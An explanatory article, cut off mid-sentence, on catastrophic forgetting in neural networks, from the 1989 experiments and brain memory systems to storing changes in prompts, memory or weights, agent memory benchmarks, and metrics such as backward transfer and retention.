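# Catastrophic forgetting, continual learning and self-modification in AI systems

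## Why new training damages old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of a neural network's earlier abilities, caused by training it on something new. Psychologists who used small networks to model human memory encountered it at the end of the 1980s, and it still occurs in bigger networks. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) judged that deep networks rival human intelligence in other ways but "almost completely lack" the human ability to add new skills without compromising old ones. The ability to learn from a sequence of tasks or data while keeping the results of earlier learning is called continual learning, as is the research field that pursues it.

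Anyone who maintains a trained model faces this problem, because every revision may break something that worked. Developers revise models to update facts, fix faults that users find, or add skills. In self-modification, a system changes its own weights, code, memory or instructions. Changes to the weights carry the same risk whether a person or the system proposed them.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

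A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the output. Large language models have billions of weights.

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For every weight, it calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly (these slopes together form the gradient), then moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. A number called the learning rate sets the size of the step. Gradient descent then repeats this with the next examples, often many thousands of times.

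The gradient depends only on the current weights and the current examples. If the data no longer includes examples of an old ability, no term in the loss rises when that ability gets worse, so nothing in the gradient counteracts the damage.

This would be harmless if every ability had its own weights. In an ordinary computer program, the procedure for calculating a discount is stored in a particular file, and a programmer can rewrite another file without touching it. A network doesn't keep its abilities in separate places like this. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) describes networks of this kind as storing knowledge directly in the connections among the units that do the processing. The paper reports a rerun of a simulation by the psychologist David Rumelhart that shows this. The network receives a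 concept (robin, oak, salmon) and a relation (*isa*, *has*, *can*, *is*) and must activate the right completions, which for "robin can" are grow, move and fly. Each concept first produces a pattern of activity on eight shared units, and all the network's answers about the concept depend on that pattern. After 500 passes through the training data, robin and canary had similar patterns, as did oak and pine, and the birds' patterns were closer to those of the fish than to those of any plant. The network developed this arrangement through training, without anyone specifying it.

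The researchers then taught the network only what a sparrow is, mixing that fact in with the old material, and the network gave mostly correct answers about what a sparrow has and can do. It had come to represent the sparrow with a pattern much like the robin's and the canary's, and its later weights already produced the answers "has wings" and "can fly" from such patterns. The network has no separate entry for "sparrows can fly", so nobody can change the weights that produce this answer and be sure that the answer about robins will stay the same.

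### Terms for revising a model

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. Its two main forms are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the data contain the answers, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each piece of the supplied answer. In RL, the model makes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

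Both change the model's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its outputs for each input. The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For two distributions P and Q over possible outputs y, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln [P(y) / Q(y)],

in units called nats, because the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose a model answers yes to some question with probability 0.9 and no with probability 0.1, and after fine-tuning the two stand at 0.5 each. With the old policy as P, the divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. With the new policy as P it is about 0.51. The direction matters because the average runs over the outputs that P favours. D(old‖new) becomes large where the new model has almost dropped an answer that the old one often gave; D(new‖old) becomes large where the new model often gives an answer that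 the old one almost never gave.

The KL divergence between a model's old and new policies measures how much the model has changed, and not every change is damage. For example, a model that has learned to correct a common error has also moved away from its old policy. The figure applies only to the inputs used to measure it.

### A model with two weights

Forgetting does not need a large network, or even a layered one. Take a model that computes

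output = w1·x1 + w2·x2

and starts with the weights (1, 1). Task A requires the output 2 for the input (1, 1), and the model already gets it right: 1 + 1 = 2. Task B, the new one, requires the output 3 for the input (1, 0). Here the model gives 1.

Let the loss be half the squared error. The gradient is then the error times the input, so one step of training changes the weights by

−(learning rate) × (error) × (x1, x2).

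On task B, the input is (1, 0) and the error is 1 − 3 = −2. Training changes only the first weight, because the second weight's input is zero. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first weight goes from 1 to 2, then to 2.5, then to 2.75, and converges to 3. Training on B alone therefore leads to the weights (3, 1), which solve task B but make the output for task A 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

One could take this as proof that the model was too small for two tasks. It was not. The weights (3, −1) give 3 for task B and 3 − 1 = 2 for task A. Both tasks fit, and training on B never led there because no example of A was present to push the second weight down. The damage came from a missing training signal. (A third task might well have had no solution with two weights; limits of capacity exist, but they are not what went wrong here.)

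Putting the signal back is enough to repair the result. Let each step on B alternate with a step on A, at the same learning rate:

| Steps on B so far | B alone: weights | Output for A (should be 2) | Output for B (should be 3) | Alternating with A: weights | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 |
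| 2 | (2.5, 1) | 3.5 | 2.5 | (1.875, 0.125) | 2 | 1.875 |
| 3 | (2.75, 1) | 3.75 | 2.75 | (2.156, −0.156) | 2 | 2.156 |
| limit | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |

Alternating between the tasks reaches the weights that serve both, but more slowly. Each step of training on B alone halves the remaining error on B, whereas each alternating round removes only a quarter of it. After eight steps on B, the error is below 0.01 with training on B alone and still 0.2 with alternation.

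One training step on B changes the output for A by −(learning rate) × (error on B) × (the overlap of the two inputs), where the overlap is the sum of their products, here 1·1 + 1·0 = 1. If task B had used the input (1, −1), the overlap would have been 1 − 1 = 0, and training on B would not have changed the output for A, however long it continued. For small steps in a deep network with a single output, nearly the same formula holds, with the gradients of the two outputs in place of the two inputs.

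Shared weights can spread a benefit or a fault, depending on whether the tasks agree. If the right answer to task A had been 4 all along, training on B would have corrected A without any further training on A. The network learned that the sparrow has wings in roughly the same way.

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named the problem in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their main experiment ("connectionist" is the usual word for neural-network models in psychology). McCloskey and Cohen first trained a standard network on the 17 "ones" sums, 1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9, until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" sums, 2+1 through 2+9 and 1+2 through 9+2, and kept testing it on the ones. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell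 from 100% to 20%. Five trials later the figure was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of the ones right. Even performance on 1+2 and 2+1, which belong to both sets, dropped sharply in the first trials.

Researchers expected new learning to interfere with old, but the extent of the interference surprised them. A second experiment showed it by comparing the network with people. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had asked volunteers to learn a list of word pairs, then a second list that gave the same first words new partners. McCloskey and Cohen built a network for the same task, and McClelland and colleagues compared its results with the human ones. People forgot the old pairs gradually and could still recall more than half of them once they had mastered the new list. The network lost practically all the old pairs before it got any of the new ones right, even though its input included a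 signal for which list the experimenter wanted, so the two lists did not contradict each other.

McCloskey and Cohen tried to reduce the forgetting by adding units to the middle layer, changing the learning rate, giving the network extra practice on the first list, and freezing some of the weights. None of these changes helped enough. Yet the same kind of network easily learned both lists when it was trained on them together. This is the two-weight example at a larger scale, and it is the best reason to attribute the forgetting to the order of training rather than the size of the network.

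Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same result with a different task. His networks studied items one after another and then had to recognise them, as participants do in a standard memory experiment. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones also either fell with more learning or went up and down, whereas people generally get better at this the more they study. Ratcliff was testing whether such networks could model human memory, and both results counted against them. French notes that Ratcliff tested several types of network and patterns of different sizes, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to a single design.

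These results may not generalize, because the networks were tiny and the scoring was strict. In the early studies, an old answer counted as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its original value. Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed measuring how quickly a network relearns the old material instead, and they often found that networks that had failed the strict test recovered their answers after very little retraining. In those cases, the new training had disrupted the old ability without erasing it. But French reports that later work found that not all catastrophic forgetting is this shallow.

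The choice of material also matters. The word pairs were arbitrary, so learning one pair didn't help with another. McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, and found that later learning in that domain no longer caused catastrophic interference, presumably because new items looked much like old ones. A present-day language model has had an enormous amount of such preparation, so it should not be expected to collapse to zero in 15 steps just because a network for adding single digits did. The early experiments establish the mechanism and show that it can be severe, but they give no estimate of how much a large pretrained model will lose in a given update.

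French suggests that forgetting may be due to "weight cliffs", places where a small change in the weights ruins earlier learning. He cites Kolen and Pollack, who trained a minimal network from 40,000 different starting points and found that tiny differences between them had very large effects on training time. This is evidence about how training starts, and only indirect evidence about what happens to an ability the network already has. Weight cliffs may well exist, but forgetting does not depend on them, since the two-weight model has a smooth loss and training on B still ruined task A.

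### Stability, plasticity and the memory systems of the brain

Stability is the ability to keep old behaviour, and plasticity is the ability to acquire new behaviour. The stability-plasticity dilemma is the problem of building a system that responds to new input without being radically disrupted by it. French traces the dilemma to Stephen Grossberg's work in the early 1980s and treats it as a problem for any model of memory, with catastrophic forgetting as its extreme form.

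Both extremes are easy to build. A lookup table adds new entries without disturbing the old ones, but it can't handle an input it doesn't contain. A network that trains at a high learning rate on each new input is very plastic and retains little. Grossberg and Gail Carpenter looked for a middle ground with a family of networks called adaptive resonance theory. These compare each new input with the categories they already hold, and if none matches closely enough, they assign the input to an unused unit. Other researchers kept the standard network and tried to reduce the overlap between its internal patterns. French had proposed strengthening the few most active units for each input and weakening the rest, which reduced forgetting markedly as long as there were not too many patterns to learn. But as McClelland and colleagues point out, a network with less overlap also makes less use of what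 different things have in common. For example, if its pattern for a sparrow is fully separate from its pattern for a robin, what it has learned about robins no longer helps it with sparrows.

Brains face the same dilemma and mostly forget gradually. McClelland and colleagues proposed that brains manage this with two systems that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus, a region deep in the temporal lobe, stores a new experience quickly, in patterns that overlap little with one another. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes its connections only slightly with each experience and gradually learns the structure that many experiences share. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent memories. These reactivations are mixed in with everything else the neocortex is processing, and it learns a little from each one.

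The main evidence comes from amnesia. After surgeons removed much of his hippocampus and the tissue around it, a patient known as HM could hardly form new memories of events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, while his more remote memories seemed intact. In severe cases of such amnesia, the loss reaches back 15 years or more. In animal experiments, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience later performed at chance, but rats that had the same operation after a longer delay did much better. The form or location of the memory had changed in the meantime. These results count against a simpler explanation, in which the brain stores each memory from the start in both a short-lived form that needs the hippocampus and a lasting form that does not, and the short-lived form merely decays. In that case, a later operation should never leave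 an animal with a better memory of the experience than an early one.

McClelland and colleagues explained why the neocortex should learn slowly by teaching the network that had learned about robins and oaks about penguins, which are birds but swim and cannot fly. In one version, they presented the penguin facts repeatedly and alone. The network learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser degree all plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. Its answers about other birds got much worse, while its answers about fish got slightly better because a penguin can do everything that a fish can. In the other version, they mixed the penguin facts with all the old material and kept the learning rate the same. The network took far longer to learn about penguins, but the rest of its knowledge hardly suffered.

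They also gave a statistical reason. A weight that changes a lot with each example mostly reflects the latest example, and at the highest setting of one simple learning rule they discuss, it reflects only that example. If the weight changes a little each time, it approximates an average over many examples, and only such an average can capture what holds across a whole domain. But slow learning alone doesn't prevent forgetting. In the two-weight model, with a smaller learning rate on task B, the weights still end at (3, 1), only later. The mixing protects the old knowledge, and small steps give the mixing time to work.

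"Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex" (1995) called its account provisional and acknowledged little direct evidence that the hippocampus reinstates patterns in the neocortex. The evidence for replay within the hippocampus was better. In rats, groups of 50 to 100 neurons showed the same correlations during sleep as during an earlier exploration, and had not shown them in sleep beforehand. Having both systems also doesn't guarantee protection against sudden forgetting. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They returned to 40 seconds no faster than they had switched to 8, as if nothing remained of the original lesson. Rats that had learned both intervals side by side could later switch between them quickly. The order of training therefore seems to matter even in animals with both a hippocampus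 and a neocortex, though complete erasure is only one reading of that result.

### Survival, learning and the decision to change

People discussing the revision of a trained system often conflate whether it can keep an old ability with whether it can learn a new one. In the two-weight model, the old ability could survive because the weights (3, −1) preserve it and suitable training finds them. For a large model, survival depends on the method used and has to be tested. Freezing a network preserves its old abilities but prevents it from learning new ones. Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity.

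A loss function doesn't specify who should choose the new target or decide which old abilities to keep. Someone chose 3 as the right output for task B, and someone decided that task A still mattered. If task A had become obsolete, (3, 1) would have been a good result and the extra steps on A would have been a waste of time. When human developers are in charge, someone other than the model makes these choices. A system that proposes its own revisions may be choosing the new target and also judging which of its old abilities are worth keeping.

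## Choosing where to store the change

Developers can often change what an AI product does without training the model. Suppose a company's customer-service assistant runs on a language model, and the company shortens its return period for electronics from 30 days to 14 but keeps 30 days for everything else. Developers could add the new rule to the instructions the model reads before each conversation, save it in a database, write it into a small program, or train the model on it. These options differ in cost, in how easily the company can undo them, and in what else they might break.

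*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes to an AI system by when they happen, where they are stored and how they are made. A change can happen during pre-training (the first long training on a huge body of text), during the further training that follows, or while the model is in use. It can be stored in the weights or in the harness, which is everything around the model that steers it. The harness consists of memory (information that the model can read and write), skills (tools and programs it can call) and protocols (standing instructions, rule files and message formats). The change can be made by gradient descent on external data, by gradient descent on the model's own outputs, or by a method that needs no gradients, such as editing text. Most classical research on forgetting covers one combination, in which developers update the weights of an existing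 model by gradient descent on external data.

Typing a refund rule into the instructions changes a protocol while the model is in use, without using gradients. Hou and colleagues would not call this continual learning, because a person made the edit and they reserve the term for systems that acquire and update abilities through their own experience. They also require the change to last, so a model that searches longer for one customer's answer but keeps nothing afterward would not count either.

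### One refund rule in six places

| Place | What persists | Cost | Undoing it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A sentence in the standing instructions | Almost nothing to write, but the model processes it in every conversation | Delete the sentence | The model overlooks it among long or contradictory instructions |
| External memory | A record that a search can find | Cheap to write; every use needs a search | Delete the record and any copies or summaries of it | The search misses it or returns the old rule |
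| Skill or code | A function that checks product type and date | Programming and testing | Restore the earlier version | The model doesn't call it, or enters the wrong product type |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights | Examples, a training run and tests | Remove the adapter, if it is still separate | The rule spreads to other products |
| Fast-changing parts of the network | Weights that update during use | A special design, and extra computation during use | Restore a saved state, if there is one | Later conversations overwrite the rule |
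| All weights | A new version of the model | The most training and testing | Restore the old version, which also removes every later improvement | Unrelated abilities get worse |

Hou and colleagues see a trade-off in this range. Weights take the most effort to change, but the model can use what they hold without a search. External memory is easier to write and inspect, but it works only if the search finds the right record. The context, which is all the text that a model can take in at once, is the fastest to change. But it has a fixed maximum length, and models use information in a long context unevenly, depending on where it appears.

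Code suits a rule this exact because a function compares two dates the same way every time. Reusing code can also save computation. *FlowEvo* (2026) describes an agent (a model that works through tasks in several steps, often with tools) that stores working programs and reuses them. On 71 short programming tasks for which the agent already had a suitable program, it succeeded 81.7% of the time when it wrote a new solution, 85.9% when it reused stored code, and 87.3% when it consulted stored text descriptions. The gap between code and text is only one task, but the text method processed 85% more tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text) than the code method.

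Changes outside the weights can also leave older abilities largely intact. In *Harness Continual Learning* (2026), a system revised only its harness as it worked through four sets of text problems in sequence. The version that favoured new learning averaged 76.10%, with average forgetting of 0.40%. A version with a stricter limit on damage to earlier tasks scored 70.65%. On a second sequence, which included images, the stricter version scored slightly higher, at 68.92% against 67.96%, so protecting old tasks does not always lower performance. Both sequences were short, so these results are weak evidence about a product that its developers will revise hundreds of times.

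Training is a poor way to store the refund rule. Examples about headphones and laptops would teach the model to say "14 days", but nothing in them would stop it from saying the same about books. The training data would also need examples of the unchanged rule, and the company would have to train the model again when the policy next changed. An adapter limits the damage by leaving the original weights fixed, and developers can also calculate a direct edit to the weights, but neither is as easy to check as a line of text.

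Weights are a better place for abilities that nobody can write down in a few sentences. Suppose the company also wants its assistant to judge from a customer's description whether a product is defective or was misused. The assistant could learn this skill from thousands of past cases, but no short rule captures it. An ability can also be stored in the harness first and trained into the weights later. Hou and colleagues describe SKILL0, a method that collects skills in a library and then trains selected ones into the weights. They suggest the weights for abilities that many tasks use often, and the harness for whatever is specific to one setting or not yet settled. There is no formal theory yet of when to move an ability from one to the other.

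Where the company stores a change also affects whether it survives a switch to another supplier or model. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, point out that when a better base model appears, companies that have trained a model for their own field must either keep the old one and accept its limits or switch and rebuild their specialised abilities. A written refund rule is easier to move, because the company can copy it to the new model. But Hou and colleagues argue that text and skill libraries are tied to the project or software framework they were written for, and transfer less readily to a new setting than abilities in the weights do. These claims are compatible, since harness changes can be easier to move between models even if weight changes transfer better between tasks.

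### Parts that learn at different speeds

Researchers at Google have tried to build a network that can store changes in its own weights during use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) starts from the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. A transformer has two main kinds of component. Attention calculates afresh how each new piece of text relates to the text before it. The feedforward blocks hold much of what the model learned in training, and their weights stay fixed during use. The paper describes these as the two extremes of update frequency, infinity for attention and zero for the feedforward blocks. If a customer mentions the new refund rule, attention can use it at once, but the rule never reaches the feedforward weights and is lost when the conversation ends. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to the type of amnesia the patient HM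 had.

Their remedy is to add speeds in between. In place of a single feedforward block, the network has several, each with its own update interval, which together form a "continuum memory system". Suppose, for illustration, that one block updates after every 10 messages, the next after every 1,000 and the slowest after every 100,000. The refund rule would then pass through the network roughly like this:

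1. The fast block picks up the rule within a few messages. It can also lose it quickly, because the next messages, about late parcels, change the same weights.
2. If the rule keeps coming up, it also affects the block that updates every 1,000 messages. A customer's one-off mistake about the refund period has much less influence there, because it is a small part of what that block learns from.
3. Over a longer period the rule reaches the slowest block, which changes least often and keeps what it has learned for longest.
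4. If the fast block loses the rule, a slower one may still hold it, and the network can partly recover it.

The prototype, called Hope, combines this memory with a second component that changes its own weights as it processes input. That component builds on Titans, an earlier Google design in which a small memory network updates itself whenever the input differs from what it predicted. In Hope, the component also learns its own update procedure. The paper calls it "self-modifying", but it changes only its own weights and does not rewrite its code or choose its own goals.

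The name Nested Learning comes from a wider theory behind the design, in which Behrouz and colleagues treat training itself as a form of memory. Gradient descent with momentum, for example, keeps a running summary of earlier gradients and uses it in the next step. A model and its training procedure can then be seen as several learning problems nested inside one another, each with its own data and speed.

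Google's tests of Hope included learning a new language, learning classes of items that arrived in sequence, answering questions about new documents, and finding details in long texts. According to an article by IBM, Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and several other designs, and scored higher on common-sense questions. Hope and Titans also beat two competing designs at finding details in long texts. None of these comparisons reported by IBM shows whether a deployed model would keep its old abilities through months of updates. The paper calls the results "promising". Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), went further and presented the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting.

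That second possibility is doubtful. As in the two-weight model, slower learning only delays the damage, and a slow block keeps an old ability only if relevant material continues to arrive. Customers will keep asking about returning books, so the assistant would keep practising the 30-day rule, but it wouldn't regularly practise an ability that it needs once a year.

Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, also saw practical limits. Companies trust a model with fixed weights because what worked yesterday should work today, but one that keeps learning could start to behave differently for different users. For example, two customers with the same laptop might get different answers about a refund. Users could also deliberately teach the model things, and a persistent customer might persuade it that the refund window is 90 days.

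### Forgetting in external memory

Freezing the weights protects them completely, but the product's behaviour can still change. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent with frozen weights still changes as it compresses its history, searches a growing store and revises recorded facts. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that external memory therefore has its own stability-plasticity dilemma. If the refund assistant saves every conversation, its store will soon hold hundreds of records that mention 30 days and a handful that mention 14, and a search may return the wrong ones. If it saves very little, the store stays tidy but goes out of date.

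A correct record can also do harm when an agent retrieves it for the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that learns a rule for fixing errors at the limits of a range. If all its tasks share one memory, the agent may later apply that rule to sorting problems.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents learn from experience, using six series of related tasks. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables and columns have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so its scores should improve if it remembers how the database works. Halfway through, the benchmark renames the tables and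 changes the format of some columns, which makes part of what the agent has learned wrong.

A strong model may score well without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem, and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The best system's gain was about 25%. The simplest method keeps the whole history in the context. The others include a notepad that the model maintains; Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant; ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons; and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which shorten their history as it grows.

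| Model | Method | Gain (95% interval) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history | 25.4% (± 3.6) | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% (± 5.7) | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% (± 3.4) | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% (± 5.9) | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history | 20.1% (± 9.1) | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% (no interval) | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% (± 2.5) | $62.8 |
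| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% (± 3.0) | $14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% (± 3.0) | $13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole history | 6.2% (± 3.8) | $15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues' figures show that elaborate memory often costs more without helping the agent learn more. ACE was the most expensive system they tested and among the least effective. The figures only partly support their stronger conclusion that simply keeping the history outperforms dedicated memory systems. Keeping the history clearly beat the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it tied with Mem0 on GPT-5.4. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad had the higher gain, though the intervals overlap.

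The benchmark from Asawa and colleagues also measures stability and plasticity separately. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the conditions change, when only older experience can help, and plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and the whole-history method adapted fastest. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its whole history, showed almost no stability. In the database task, many systems also kept early mistakes even when feedback showed their answers were wrong.

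A benchmark can hide such differences if its tasks are largely unrelated. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task sequence. "Compositional" sequences were built so that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while "naive" sequences had no such guarantee. To see which parts of a memory design matter, the researchers also built MemProbe, which stores past interactions, general insights and skills, and filters out unreliable experiences before saving them. The compositional sequences clearly showed which memory designs helped agents learn, but the naive ones barely did. On naive sequences and held-out tasks, memory often brought little gain and sometimes made results worse.

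The best accuracy listed for Shu and colleagues' coding tasks is 66.7% on a compositional sequence and 44.5% on a naive one. On held-out tasks afterwards, the best results are 71.7% and 70.8%, respectively. The listing has no scores without memory, and the two sequences may differ in difficulty, so the gap between 66.7% and 44.5% does not show how much memory helps. The similar held-out results fit the finding that lessons from one sequence often help little elsewhere.

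Memory is still usually better than none. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten combinations of harness and memory with ten models over 346 rounds, and every memory setup beat the same harness without memory. But an added memory system scored below the harness's built-in memory in 11 of 50 comparisons. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), agents doing a series of research tasks on energy systems received summary cards from their own earlier tasks, cards from an unrelated series, or no cards. With two of the models, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated cards improved results by similar amounts. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having any such notes in the prompt, whatever their subject. A company that wants to know whether its assistant has learned from past refund cases should test it with irrelevant records as well as with an empty memory.

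### Whether general ability needs weight updates

These results bear on a dispute, described in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, about how serious the lack of continual learning is. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" and said researchers would not overcome this major obstacle to general intelligence within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the problem may be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way".

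Those on Patel's side argue that an AI system needs some way to put experience into its weights. People get better at a job through practice in ways they could not fully describe, and a written summary loses much of what they learned. As Hou and colleagues recount the argument, this happens even in programming, where text works best. An agent may find an important optimisation, shorten its notes, and later undo the optimisation because its notes no longer include the reason for it. The refund assistant could lose its judgement about defective products in the same way.

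Others doubt that the mechanism matters. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that, if companies keep scaling their systems, they will get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". He thinks a system with enough context, computation and stored information will behave as if it learned. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the more limited claim that models can transform the economy and society at roughly their current level, even if they never learn continually. That is compatible with Patel's view, since a technology can have large effects without being generally intelligent.

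Asawa and colleagues' benchmark provides some evidence for each side. Keeping the full history worked at least as well as most attempts to condense it, which supports the worry about summaries. The results also show that models can learn a fair amount from context alone. But the task series mostly had only some tens of problems, so the researchers did not test what happens when years of experience no longer fit in the context. They also did not test any method that updates weights. When an agent sticks to a mistaken belief about a database while the correction is in its context, the problem is how the model uses information, so storing the correction in the weights would not necessarily help.

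Hou and colleagues take a middle position. They think harness engineering already provides part of what continual learning is meant to provide, and that general assistants are nearing the limit of what harness engineering can achieve. They also think a system that can expand its own abilities across fields is still far off, and that longer contexts and larger memories alone will not produce one.

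By early October 2026, with less than three months left in the year, published evidence had not confirmed Douglas's prediction. Asawa and colleagues called reliable learning during use an open problem, and the best system they tested achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. The newest model in their tests dates from April 2026, so later models may do better. Douglas did not define "satisfying". If it means an assistant that keeps useful notes about a customer or a codebase, products already did that when he made the prediction. If it means a model that gets steadily better at a job through practice and keeps its other abilities, nobody had publicly demonstrated one.

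## Measuring what a revision has broken

Suppose the company does train its refund assistant to tell defective products from misused ones. Testing the new skill is easy. To find out what the training broke, developers also need a record of what the model could do before. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose test items for the new skill, for the old abilities that the developers want to protect, and for some held-out tasks, which play no part in the training or in the data that protects old abilities.
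2. Run the current model on all the items and save every answer, not only the scores.
3. Train the model.
4. Run the new model on the same items with the same prompts, settings and scoring rules, and compare the answers item by item.

Developers need held-out tasks because a model will probably keep the abilities it practises during training, even if it loses others. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family on a new task and took their protective data from four older tasks. They then tested the models on four other tasks, which cover school science, common sense and arithmetic word problems. These four had no influence on how the protective data was chosen or produced. A task is no longer held out once developers adjust their training to improve the model's score on it.

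### The accuracy matrix

When a model learns several tasks in sequence, researchers usually record the results in a table that David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). Each row stands for a moment in training and each column for a task, so the entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after the model has finished training on task i. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

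| After training on | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | | |
| Task 2 | 70 | 88 | |
| Task 3 | 60 | 80 | 85 |

The final average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (60 + 80 + 85)/3 = 75.

Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks. For each task except the last, take the final accuracy minus the accuracy just after the model learned that task, then average:

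backward transfer = [(60 − 90) + (80 − 88)]/2 = −19.

A negative value means that later training did damage on average, and a positive one that it helped.

Average forgetting is the model's best accuracy on a task before the final round of training minus its final accuracy, averaged over the earlier tasks. In the example, that gives [(90 − 60) + (88 − 80)]/2 = 19, which is backward transfer with the opposite sign. The two measures differ in size if accuracy on a task improves for a while after the model has learned it. If accuracy on task 1 had risen to 94 after training on task 2 and then dropped to 60, average forgetting would be (34 + 8)/2 = 21, but backward transfer would still be −19.

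A model that learned each task to 75% and forgot nothing would also have a final average of 75, so the average alone can't distinguish poor learning from forgetting. The columns distinguish the two and show when the forgetting happened. The score on task 1 fell 20 points while the model learned task 2 and another 10 while it learned task 3.

For a pretrained language model, the table of test results needs an extra row at the top for the model's scores before any revision. The model acquired most of its abilities before the first recorded task, so developers need those scores to measure what it has lost. They can add more rows by testing during training as well as at the end.

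### Losses that an average hides

Each entry in the matrix is an average over test items, so it can stay the same while the answers behind it change. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, on 256 medical exam questions and then compared its answers before and after training on the four held-out tasks, with 512 items each. Average accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points, but about 73 of the 2,048 answers (3.56%) went from right to wrong, and about 74 (3.61%) went from wrong to right.

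Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that a model's gains on some questions shouldn't cancel out its losses on others, because knowing one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Similarly, improvements on other questions don't help a customer who got a correct answer last week and gets a wrong one today.

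Retention counts only the losses:

retention = (items correct both before and after)/(items correct before).

Cho and colleagues' 3.56% is a share of all items, so the model kept less than 96.44% of its correct answers. It would have kept 95.6% of them if it had answered 80% of the items correctly beforehand, and 92.9% if it had answered 50% correctly.

The gap between accuracy and retention can be much wider. In another of their tests, a smaller Qwen model learned to classify the stance of Chinese texts, at one of the higher learning rates they tried. Its average accuracy on the held-out tasks fell by about 3 points, which a developer might accept. But it lost almost 18% of the answers it had previously got right, and its accuracy on the worst-hit task fell by nearly 20 points.

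Some lost answers were only lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random on two-option questions, both before and after training, will appear to forget 25% of all the items, since it has a 50% chance of being right the first time and a 50% chance of being wrong the second. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the losses that guessing alone would produce. With k options per question, a model that guesses evenly makes one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones, so the expected share of chance losses is

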